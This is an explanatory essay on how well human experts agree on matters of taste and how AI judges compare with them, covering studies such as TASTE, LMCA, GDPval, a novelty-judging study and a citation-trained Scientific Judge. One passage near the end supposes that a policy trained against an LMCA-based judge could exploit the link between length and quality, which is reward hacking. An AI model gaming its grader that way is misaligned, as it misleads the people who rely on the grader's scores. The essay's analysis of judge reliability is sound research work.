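Judging visual design depends more on taste than peer review does, since a peer reviewer may also find an error in a proof. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) had AI models produce four versions of each of 100 phone screens. Twenty participants then judged the same 600 pairs of versions. On average, two participants agreed on 62.4% of pairs (a kappa of 0.25). Agreement reached 72% for forms but was only 54–57% for screens such as media players and login pages.

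It is unclear how expert these participants were. The 2026 paper describes them as ranging from students who had taken a design course to people with design-related jobs. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same data, describes all 20 as professional designers.

Thirteen of the participants later returned to the 106 most evenly split pairs, explained their choices and had the chance to change them. They kept 92.7% of their choices. The researchers showed them their earlier choices, which must have encouraged consistency, but in their explanations some people also repeatedly favored simple screens and others complete ones. Each person's emphasis on readability or visual polish in half of the design tasks closely matched their emphasis in the other half (a correlation of 0.92). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect settled preferences.

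Agreement also depends on which pairs the researchers choose. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot by the company Chance AI in which three experts agreed on every pair of books, brands and technical designs. All five AI models in the test also made the same choice as the experts every time. The pairs were too easy, so the perfect agreement is weak evidence of how often experts would agree on harder ones.

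### Carelessness, predictions and values

Suppose three reviewers reject a research proposal that a fourth wants to fund. One overlooked the control experiment. Another read everything but expects the method to fail on larger models. The third thinks the method will work but doesn't consider the question important. The first disagreement comes from carelessness, the second from a different factual prediction, and the third from different values. All three are recorded as the same verdict, but they need different remedies.

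Expert disagreements have several causes. After the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the conference chairs showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In some cases, one committee had found a faulty proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. In others, experts disagreed about how valuable the contribution was. In 48% of the responses, the senior members called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

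In simpler labeling tasks, more of the disagreement may be plain error. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators sorted their own disagreements by cause. At first they gave identical answers on 34–82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that didn't really conflict, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective.

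Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw finer distinctions, separating ambiguity from error as a source of disagreement. They make the same practical point, that disagreements that look alike in the data often need different fixes. The common fixes are discussion, more raters and better instructions.

**Discussion** works well against carelessness, because a colleague can point out a paragraph that somebody missed. It can also improve predictions if one person knows of an experiment that the other doesn't. When AI safety researchers discussed research proposals in pairs, their agreement rose from 53% to 68% (*TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), though part of the rise came from keeping only confident judgments. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion. People who talk to each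 other may converge on a view that another group wouldn't share. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

**More raters** reduce the effect of random slips and of mistaken predictions that people make independently. If the scores of two three-person committees correlate at 0.55, the scores of two ten-person committees should correlate at about 0.80. But adding raters doesn't correct a mistake that they all make. If people differ in their values, a larger panel gives a more stable average of those values but doesn't make the people agree more.

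Better instructions remove ambiguity, but a reviewer can't learn from them whether an experiment will work. They can settle differences in values only by specifying whose values count. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score rigor, clarity, originality and significance separately, and that the program committee decide how to combine the scores. This would probably make decisions more consistent, because the same weights would apply to every reviewer's scores.

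Experts can disagree widely even when they have detailed instructions. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026), experienced professionals scored about 300 AI-generated product ideas using the same rubric, which described each score level. Agreement on the exact scores was often close to chance, and sometimes below it. Agreement on which ideas were above average was higher, but that measure doesn't correct for chance. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about one third on it.

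### How high a grader can score

An automated grader can score higher than the level of agreement between humans, as a short derivation shows. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound for an automatic classifier, can therefore be too pessimistic.

Suppose that every pair of items has a right answer, and that each judge independently finds it with probability p. With only two options, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

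agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with the labels in their benchmark 77% of the time. Putting 0.77 into the formula gives a p, the chance that a human is right, of about 0.87. A perfect grader would therefore agree with a single human about 87% of the time, 10 points more often than another human would. It would agree with the majority verdict of three such humans about 95% of the time, because a majority is right more often than one person.

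The 77% is a composite estimate, based on scores that different researchers gave to the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, which would raise the ceiling to 91%.

The derivation makes several assumptions:

- *Equal skill.* If the people who supplied the labels were more accurate than the people who checked them, the ceiling is higher than 87%.
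- *Equal difficulty.* Suppose that 54% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin tosses. Judges still agree 77% of the time, but now a perfect grader also agrees with a single human only 77% of the time. If difficulty varies and the other assumptions hold, the ceiling is somewhere between 77% and 87%.
- *Independent errors.* Judges who share a bias agree with each other even when they are wrong, so the formula makes them look too accurate. *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of AI-written literature reviews, illustrates this with AI judges. Two of them agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, including those on which they matched experts poorly. People trained in the same tradition could share biases too.

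The design study allows a rough check of the simple formula, which gives a p of 0.75 for 62.4% agreement between individuals. If all pairs were equally hard, about 24 of the 600 should have split the 20 participants 10–10 or 11–9, but 106 did. Individual choices matched the majority about 70% of the time, so the formula's 75% is too high here, but a grader could still agree with individuals more often than the 62.4% they agree with each other.

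The most important assumption is that a right answer exists. If 87% of judges always prefer bold proposals, 13% always prefer safe ones, and every pair contains one of each, then two randomly chosen judges agree 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time. This is the same rate as before, but nobody has made a mistake. A grader that always picks the bold proposal agrees with a randomly chosen judge 87% of the time. It looks perfect by the earlier calculation, but it always picks the proposal that 13% of judges like less.

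Agreement between people doesn't show whether they differ because of random error or settled preferences. Asking the same people again helps, because someone who errs at random will sometimes contradict an earlier verdict, while someone with a settled preference won't. In the Twitter study, annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other in nearly every dataset, so at least some of their differences were lasting.

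### Hume's standard of taste

In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume considered whether taste can have right answers. DesignPref opens with the essay's line that beauty "is no quality in things themselves", but Hume presents this view in order to answer it. He observes that people say all tastes are equal, yet nobody takes this seriously when one writer is far better than another. Some works, such as Homer's, have also pleased readers in very different countries and centuries.

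Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Few people have all of these qualities, and critics disagree partly because each falls short in some way. Their joint verdict can still be a standard, much as an average of several imperfect measurements can be more accurate than any one of them.

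This would give the ceiling calculation the right answer it needs, even if beauty doesn't exist apart from the people who perceive it. The right answer is whatever qualified judges would jointly choose, and p is the chance that a single judge matches it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a creative domain as one where groups of people, not fixed outside standards, decide what has merit.

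One objection is that Hume's argument is circular if good works are defined as those that good critics approve of, and good critics as those who approve of good works. The reply is that most of a critic's qualifications can be tested without knowing which works are good. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and found to contain a key on a leather strap. Practice and breadth of reading are also easy to establish. The reply seems right, but the key shows only that the two men could detect the flavors, not that a wine without them is better.

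The choice of judges can greatly affect the result. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by trained writers with AI-written ones in the style of the same well-known authors. The readers were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programs and 516 college-educated members of the public, none of whom knew who had written what. When the AI models had only instructions and examples, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers preferred the AI ones. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the expert readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

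The trained readers mostly agreed with each other, while members of the public hardly did. A shared dislike of the clichés in AI prose could explain some of this agreement. It can't explain all of it, because the trained readers' kappa rose to 0.67 after the researchers trained a model on each author's books, which removed most of those clichés. The trained readers then slightly preferred the AI passages. But people from similar writing programs may also have learned the same conventions, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they perceive more than the public does.

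### What an average leaves out

Hume accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding which age is right. Averaging readers' ratings hides such differences. Suppose half of a story's readers rate it 7 and the other half rate it 1. Its average is 4, so it ranks below a bland story that everyone rates 5, even though half of the readers would much prefer the divisive one.

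In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), readers disagreed little about stories with an average rating above 5.5 and much more about those between 3.5 and 5.5. A middling average often meant that readers were divided, not that they all found the story mediocre. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because an average near the top of a scale leaves little room for low ratings.

Averaging experts' judgments also makes a grader worse at predicting individual experts. Hirota and colleagues found that AI judges matched an expert more closely when given that expert's own past scores than when given other experts' scores. In DesignPref, models trained on one designer's choices correctly predicted that designer's other choices 60.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on 20 times as much data from all the designers.

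The difference is real but small, and shared taste still accounts for most of what these models can predict. In the 2026 design paper, a method that used only other people's choices predicted a new person's preferences 61.1% of the time. Adding eight comparisons by that person raised this to only 62.1%, although eight is very little to learn from.

*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that estimates a separate answer for each group of judges, instead of a single average, while still giving less weight to careless annotators. *NUTMEG* argues that the usual methods risk discarding valid minority judgments as errors because they treat the consensus as correct. Separate answers preserve those judgments, but a developer who trains one model for everyone still has to decide how much each group's taste should count.

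## Comparing AI judges with expert opinion

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested AI judges against experts on research proposals, philosophical arguments and office work, none of which has an answer key. The judges' results range from little better than guessing to fairly close to the experts, and depend heavily on which items the researchers chose and how they worded the question.

### Choosing between research proposals

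The 77% agreement in the ceiling calculation comes from TASTE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Baig and colleagues published it in August 2026 through a fellowship program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They started from 93 proposals by professional researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. The same model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of the researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one colleague.

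Across all judgments, agreement with researchers outside the discussion pair was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. Agreement rose only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Discussion alone therefore didn't produce the rise from 53% to 68% mentioned earlier.

Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This raised agreement by another 15 percentage points, but only 166 of 979 confident comparisons passed. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166, so they also limited each proposal to ten appearances. The 77% applies to the final benchmark, which has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

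The 77% therefore applies only to clear cases. Without the filtering, researchers hardly agreed at all, and a judge can't do well against labels that are close to random. Filtering left labels consistent enough to test a judge against, but it also removed the close calls, which were much more common. A model that reached 77% on TASTE would match researchers on the easy choices but might still be no help with the close ones.

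No model has come close to that. The 19 models tested scored from about 41% to 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so almost all of the models are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. If 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be expected to be about 60% too. The uncertainty is larger than these margins suggest because many pairs share a proposal.

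There is somewhat better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. In their summary of the work, Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and the 69% come from the same runs, it was right on about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question.

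Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the result has a plausible cause. Researchers and models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Their written justifications relied on the question in 42% of cases when both proposals shared it, compared with 5% when they didn't. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. So some of the gap between models and researchers comes from the models applying the wrong criterion, which is easier to fix than poor judgment.

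Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences was a less reliable remedy, since it helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. Judging from their justifications, this may be because the models often just checked which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Baig and colleagues also posted their results, objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. The objection is fair if their first impressions are treated as expert judgment, and the discussions only partly address it.

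### Good designs and valuable questions

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17%, and 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about earlier work. A better judge could misread less often and predict more accurately than the researchers, but greater capability wouldn't determine how much weight importance deserves.

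A test in political science separates these two kinds of judgment more clearly. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field and Hall's former advisor, as examples of good work. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals.

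Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were PhD candidates in American politics, chosen because they didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its research question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about something important if nobody knew the results yet.

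The models improved quickly at design. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 lost more often than it won. The early models tended to suggest comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. Nearly all the 2026 models won more often than they lost. They looked for natural experiments, where something close to chance decides who is affected.

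The comparison favored Snyder because many of the papers are decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger causal evidence than they did then. The papers' designs are therefore easier to beat than those a leading researcher would propose today.

The models still mostly lost on the value of the question, and Hall and Myers offer two explanations. Models may not yet have learned what makes research on politics important, or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in political research, which would leave the models nothing to learn. The second explanation is supported by the human graders, who did not consistently agree about which questions were more valuable. Hall and Myers suggest that a good question might be what the economist Alex Imas calls a "relational good", something people value because a human made it.

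The second explanation can't fully account for the results, because graders who chose at random would have given the models about half of the wins. The graders also didn't know who had written what, so human authorship could have swayed them only if they guessed it from the text.

However, graders can share a real preference even when their agreement is low. Suppose each grader prefers Snyder's question in 65% of pairs, with those pairs chosen at random for each grader. Two graders would then agree on 54.5% of pairs, the rate expected by chance given that preference (a kappa of 0), and the models would still clearly lose. So the graders may share a weak preference for Snyder's questions that shows up only in the average. An AI judge could learn that average, but the average would be a poor guide to any single pair. Alternatively, the AI graders may account for most of the models' losses.

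### Arguments and office work

Experts may agree more when they judge something narrower than the value of a whole project. The conceptual-reasoning benchmark LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) relies on this. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) write in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that nobody can check whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but people on both sides can often recognize a good objection to it. Each item in LMCA is an objection to a short text that defends a position. Experts rate how central the attacked point is, how strongly the objection attacks it, how correct and clear the objection is, and how good it is overall.

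In one item, the position text tries to derive a moral conclusion purely from facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise only states what somebody believes, and three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another objection is that premise 2 makes a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. This objection is correct, and the experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, wrongly accepted the first objection, rating it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness.

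LMCA has since grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the results. A correlation measures whether ratings rise and fall together, so a judge that is consistently too generous can still score well. The benchmark's makers estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' own ratings are noisy.

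In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the broader Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6 out of an estimated possible 91. LMCA makes up 60% of this index, and the other 40% comes from a test of logical consistency and a multiple-choice test of decision theory. Even with full marks on those two tests, Opus 5 would have needed at least 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling.

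Index scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028. Both forecasts assume that the line stays straight, but it shows no sign of flattening so far. Todd reports similar progress on RedwoodBench, in which people grade models' comments on AI alignment research notes.

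One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections, and most have no second rating, so a high score largely means agreeing with Cooper. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the objections, and Cooper and colleagues say that people agreed with each other more than they agreed with models. The ratings are therefore unlikely to reflect only one person's quirks. But the raters work closely together, and philosophers from another tradition might rate the same objections differently.

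OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) applies the same kind of test to tasks from the everyday work of experienced professionals. Its main measure is which of two deliverables experts prefer. Because expert time is expensive, OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict the experts' choices and released it as an experimental service for 220 of the tasks. The grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

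The five-point difference makes the grader look almost as good as an expert, but by the ceiling calculation a better grader could exceed 71%. The 66% is also an average over very different occupations, so it doesn't show which kinds of work the grader can handle. OpenAI kept expert comparison as its main measure, and the researchers do not consider the grader "a full substitute" for expert grading, according to the paper as quoted in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

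### How much the setup changes the verdict

These figures all come from particular judges with particular instructions. In October 2026, researchers at the nonprofit institute Ai2 and several universities measured how much the choice of judge and instructions affects AI judgments of whether a research idea is new. Developers of AI systems that generate research ideas often use such judges to filter ideas and to show that their systems produce original ones.

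*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) draws its expert judgments of originality from peer reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers used a language model to find passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality, then kept only highly rated papers whose originality no reviewer disputed and poorly rated papers whose originality no reviewer praised. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones, according to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, each in a single attempt and without access to any literature, and assumed that these were less novel than the 154 novel human ideas.

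To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 human ideas with AI-written ones without knowing which was which, and preferred the human idea every time. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge in these comparisons, had got 25 of the 30 pairs wrong. One person's judgments on 30 pairs can't validate every label, but these were the pairs most likely to reveal a problem.

A single sentence in the prompt had the largest effect. One version told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, then asked which was the novel one. Another version left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs of human and AI-written ideas, leaving out the reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its answer on 55.8% of the pairs.

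This finding doesn't depend on whether the labels are right, because if a judge gives different answers about the same two ideas, at most one of them can be correct. Some of the changes may involve a tie rather than a reversal, though, since the accuracy measure counts a tie as a failure.

No single prompt wording was best, either. The table shows how well six judges could tell whether an idea was novel when they saw one at a time, written by a human or an AI. The original prompt defined novelty and warned against giving credit for trivial contributions. The macro-F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to performance on novel and non-novel ideas.

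| Judge | Original prompt | No warning about trivial ideas | No definition of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 |

Removing the warning moved Opus 4.5 from second place to fifth and Sonnet 4.5 from fifth to second. A developer who tuned the prompt on one of these judges could easily make another worse. Opus 4.6 stayed in first place throughout, so better models may be less sensitive to the prompt. But in pairwise comparisons, the sentence about reviewers changed Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points, even when humans had written both ideas.

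The usual remedies helped little. Asking the judges to reason less lowered their scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. Giving them abstracts of five related papers raised scores by at most 16 points, and only for some models. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had rightly called a combination of two concepts novel. When given abstracts of separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients.

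A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11 points below Opus 4.6 even with unlimited web search, and it cost ten times as much. Two systems that other researchers had built specifically to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest simple prompt.

Developers most often use such judges to compare two idea-generating systems, and unstable verdicts make those comparisons unreliable. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared a stronger model's ideas with a weaker one's, changing the prompt alone reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 percentage points. A claim that one system's ideas are more novel than another's therefore means little unless it holds under several reasonable prompts.

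### Measuring a judge's biases

Researchers can often find out why a judge errs by changing only one feature of the work and seeing whether the verdict changes.

Researchers measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of proposals in both orders. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs this way. It picks the same proposal both times in 70 pairs, whichever comes first in 24, and whichever comes second in 6. The order decides the outcome in 30% of the pairs, yet the judge picks the first proposal in 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, which looks like a mild bias. The overall share of first picks, the figure from the image experiment described earlier, can therefore greatly understate how often order changes the verdict.

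On TASTE, reversing the order of each pair changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the two orders, as most researchers now do, but the models that shifted most still tended to score worst. Averaging cancels a judge's position bias but doesn't make it better at judging the content. In the novelty study, Sternlicht and colleagues showed each judge every pair six times, three in each order, and recorded an even split as a tie. In some setups, Opus 4.6 tied on 35% of pairs and Sonnet 4.5 on more than half.

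**Length and style.** Longer answers may really be better, so a judge that usually picks them isn't necessarily biased. To check for bias, researchers can compare the judge's choices with experts' choices on the same pairs. If experts pick the longer answer 55% of the time and the judge picks it 70% of the time, the 15-point difference suggests a bias. Researchers can also pad an answer with words that add nothing and see whether its score rises.

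Length can also make a judge look better than it is. Cooper and colleagues warned in 2025 that the long objections they wrote themselves for LMCA were almost always strong, while AI-written objections were weak more often than others. A judge could therefore score well by rewarding length or a human style without following the arguments. A high correlation on such a dataset is convincing only if it holds among objections of similar length and origin.

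Sternlicht and colleagues tested the effect of style by rewriting every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism, keeping the content the same. GPT-5.4 lost 8 points and GPT-5.2 lost 6 when judging ideas from the mixed set one at a time. The changes for the other four judges were small enough to be noise.

**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favor its own writing. Researchers need expert verdicts to measure it, because a model that prefers its own answers may have written the better ones. If experts choose model A's answers over model B's half of the time, and A chooses its own 60% of the time, the 10-point difference is a first estimate of self-preference. Researchers should then give the same pairs to a judge from another company. If that judge also chooses A's answers 60% of the time, the cause is probably a style that AI judges generally favor.

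The novelty scores allow a rough check for self-preference, although Sternlicht and colleagues didn't design the study for this purpose. In the test that shows one idea at a time, the three Claude judges gained about 8 points each when ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the less novel human ideas. Two of the GPT judges hardly changed, and the third gained 4 points. The novel ideas were the same in both versions, so the Claude judges must have been better at rejecting a Claude model's ideas than at rejecting the less novel human ones, which is the opposite of self-preference. In pairwise comparisons, however, judges generally did worse when one of the ideas was AI-written, whichever model had written it. This looks more like a general bias toward AI-written ideas.

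Researchers detect leniency by comparing how often AI judges and experts give each verdict. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), AI judges that had read related papers rarely called a research idea "not novel" and avoided the extremes of the scale. Pairwise comparison avoids this bias because the judge has to choose one idea even if it would rate both highly.

### What agreement with experts leaves open

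Agreement studies count every disagreement with the experts as the AI judge's mistake, but the experts may be wrong. Cooper checked for this by reviewing the human ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. The ten TASTE researchers came from two organizations in the same research community, so they may share biases, and a more capable judge would score lower if it didn't share them.

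Finding out whether a research idea is good requires carrying out the research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models by how efficiently their experiments lead to results, and *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with what researchers later published.

All of these studies used fixed items, so they also leave open whether a judge would still agree with experts about the outputs of a model trained against it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a judge on LMCA ratings and proposes using the same method to build reward models. A policy trained against such a judge could exploit the link between length and quality in LMCA, and the judge's correlation with the experts on the original dataset wouldn't reveal this.

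Cooper and colleagues added to LMCA some AI-written objections that their best judges had mistakenly rated highly, but the models that wrote these objections had not been trained against the judges.

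## Comparing AI research judgment with later results

Rating a research proposal is a kind of prediction that can be checked later. Anthropic used human judgment as the ground truth for TASTE to test models on the research tasks that are hardest to verify. Other studies compare AI judgments with later results, such as whether the experiment worked, how many papers cited it, or what the rest of the field did next. Their findings on the quality of AI research judgment conflict sharply, mainly because they measure different abilities.

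### Ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether expert ratings of research ideas still hold after someone carries the ideas out. In an earlier study, experts in language technology had rated ideas from researchers and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, without knowing the source of each idea. They scored the AI's ideas higher.

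Si and colleagues then had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, assigned at random within the topics they knew. Nineteen ideas came from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers could change details such as the datasets but not the core method. Each spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing which ideas were AI-generated. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

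| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers who got AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours against 113), which may explain a little of the drop, although reviewers gave both groups' code equal ratings for quality.

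An idea's score before the experiment was mostly a poor predictor of its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand even tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. But human experts overrated its ideas, and there is no obvious reason why experts would be better at rating untested ideas today. A grader trained on the first set of ratings would have learned to prefer the AI ideas, which turned out to be no better than the human ones and may have been worse.

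### Predicting which paper gets cited

Testing those 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of work. Citations are a much cheaper record of what became of an idea, and there are enough of them to train a model. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They define a paper's impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive:

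I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on. Nobody can observe the whole sum, so Tong and colleagues used the citations received so far.

The dataset draws on 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to 2024 and pairs papers from the same subfield and about the same date. Without this matching, a model could do well just by favoring older papers and busier fields, which collect more citations. In each pair, the more-cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. The dataset contains 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

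The resulting model, Scientific Judge, reads two titles and abstracts, reasons in writing and picks the paper it predicts will have more citations. It was trained with ordinary RLVR, using the citation record as the answer key. This allows exact scoring, but the score measures popularity among scientists.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs of papers with larger citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half of the leading paper's total. They showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the right paper both times. Under this rule, guessing at random scores 25% and always picking the first paper scores 0%. One small model scored 5.3% before training, so it must have been relying heavily on position. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from answering more consistently when the order changes,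 rather than from better judgment.

Training raised the 30-billion-parameter version's score from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training for the task. The difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers. Training therefore brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a strong general-purpose one, but not clearly beyond it. Tong and colleagues compared the judge only with other AI models, so it's unclear how well scientists would do.

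A language model may also have read about famous papers before it was trained to judge them. To rule this out, Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026. Training raised its score from 71.7% to 83.1%. On the pairs published after the underlying model's release, which the model can't have seen, the score rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. This is good evidence that the judge learned something general about which papers get cited.

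Much of the improvement transfers between fields. A version trained only on computer science scored 76.4% on the main test, and accuracy on 160 pairs of biology papers rose by a smaller amount, from 65.0% to 70.6%. The improvement also remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same computer science professor, so it doesn't come only from recognizing the work of prominent groups.

### Do citations measure merit?

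Scientists cite work they build on, so a paper's citation count partly reflects its usefulness. It also reflects the decisions of many people who didn't know they were supplying labels. Tong and colleagues compare this with Hume's joint verdict of qualified judges. The comparison is weak, because Hume requires judges to be practiced and free from prejudice, while anyone who publishes can cite. Scientists also cite papers to use their datasets or criticize the work.

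Reviewers' scores seem to support the use of citations. Scientific Judge, which was trained only on citations, picked the paper with the higher review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs from the ICLR conference. But Tong and colleagues took these pairs from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, after removing papers on which the reviewers were unsure or divided, and the median gap in scores was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Review scores and citations were almost unrelated among the accepted papers in the NeurIPS experiment, so the agreement between Scientific Judge and the reviewers may be mostly about which papers are bad.

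The judge also did well at predicting online attention, which is not a direct measure of quality. In 86.3% of 599 pairs, it picked the paper that got more attention from news outlets, social media and similar sources. Popular papers may also be better, but the judge probably learned, at least partly, what attracts notice. And since it reads only titles and abstracts, it can't tell a sound proof from a faulty one if both papers are described in the same way.

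In one example, the judge correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would be cited more than a paper on generating training data. Its stated reason was that optimization algorithms stay relevant for longer, while data-generation methods change quickly. This is a sensible basis for predicting citations, but it would apply equally if the algorithm paper contained a serious error.

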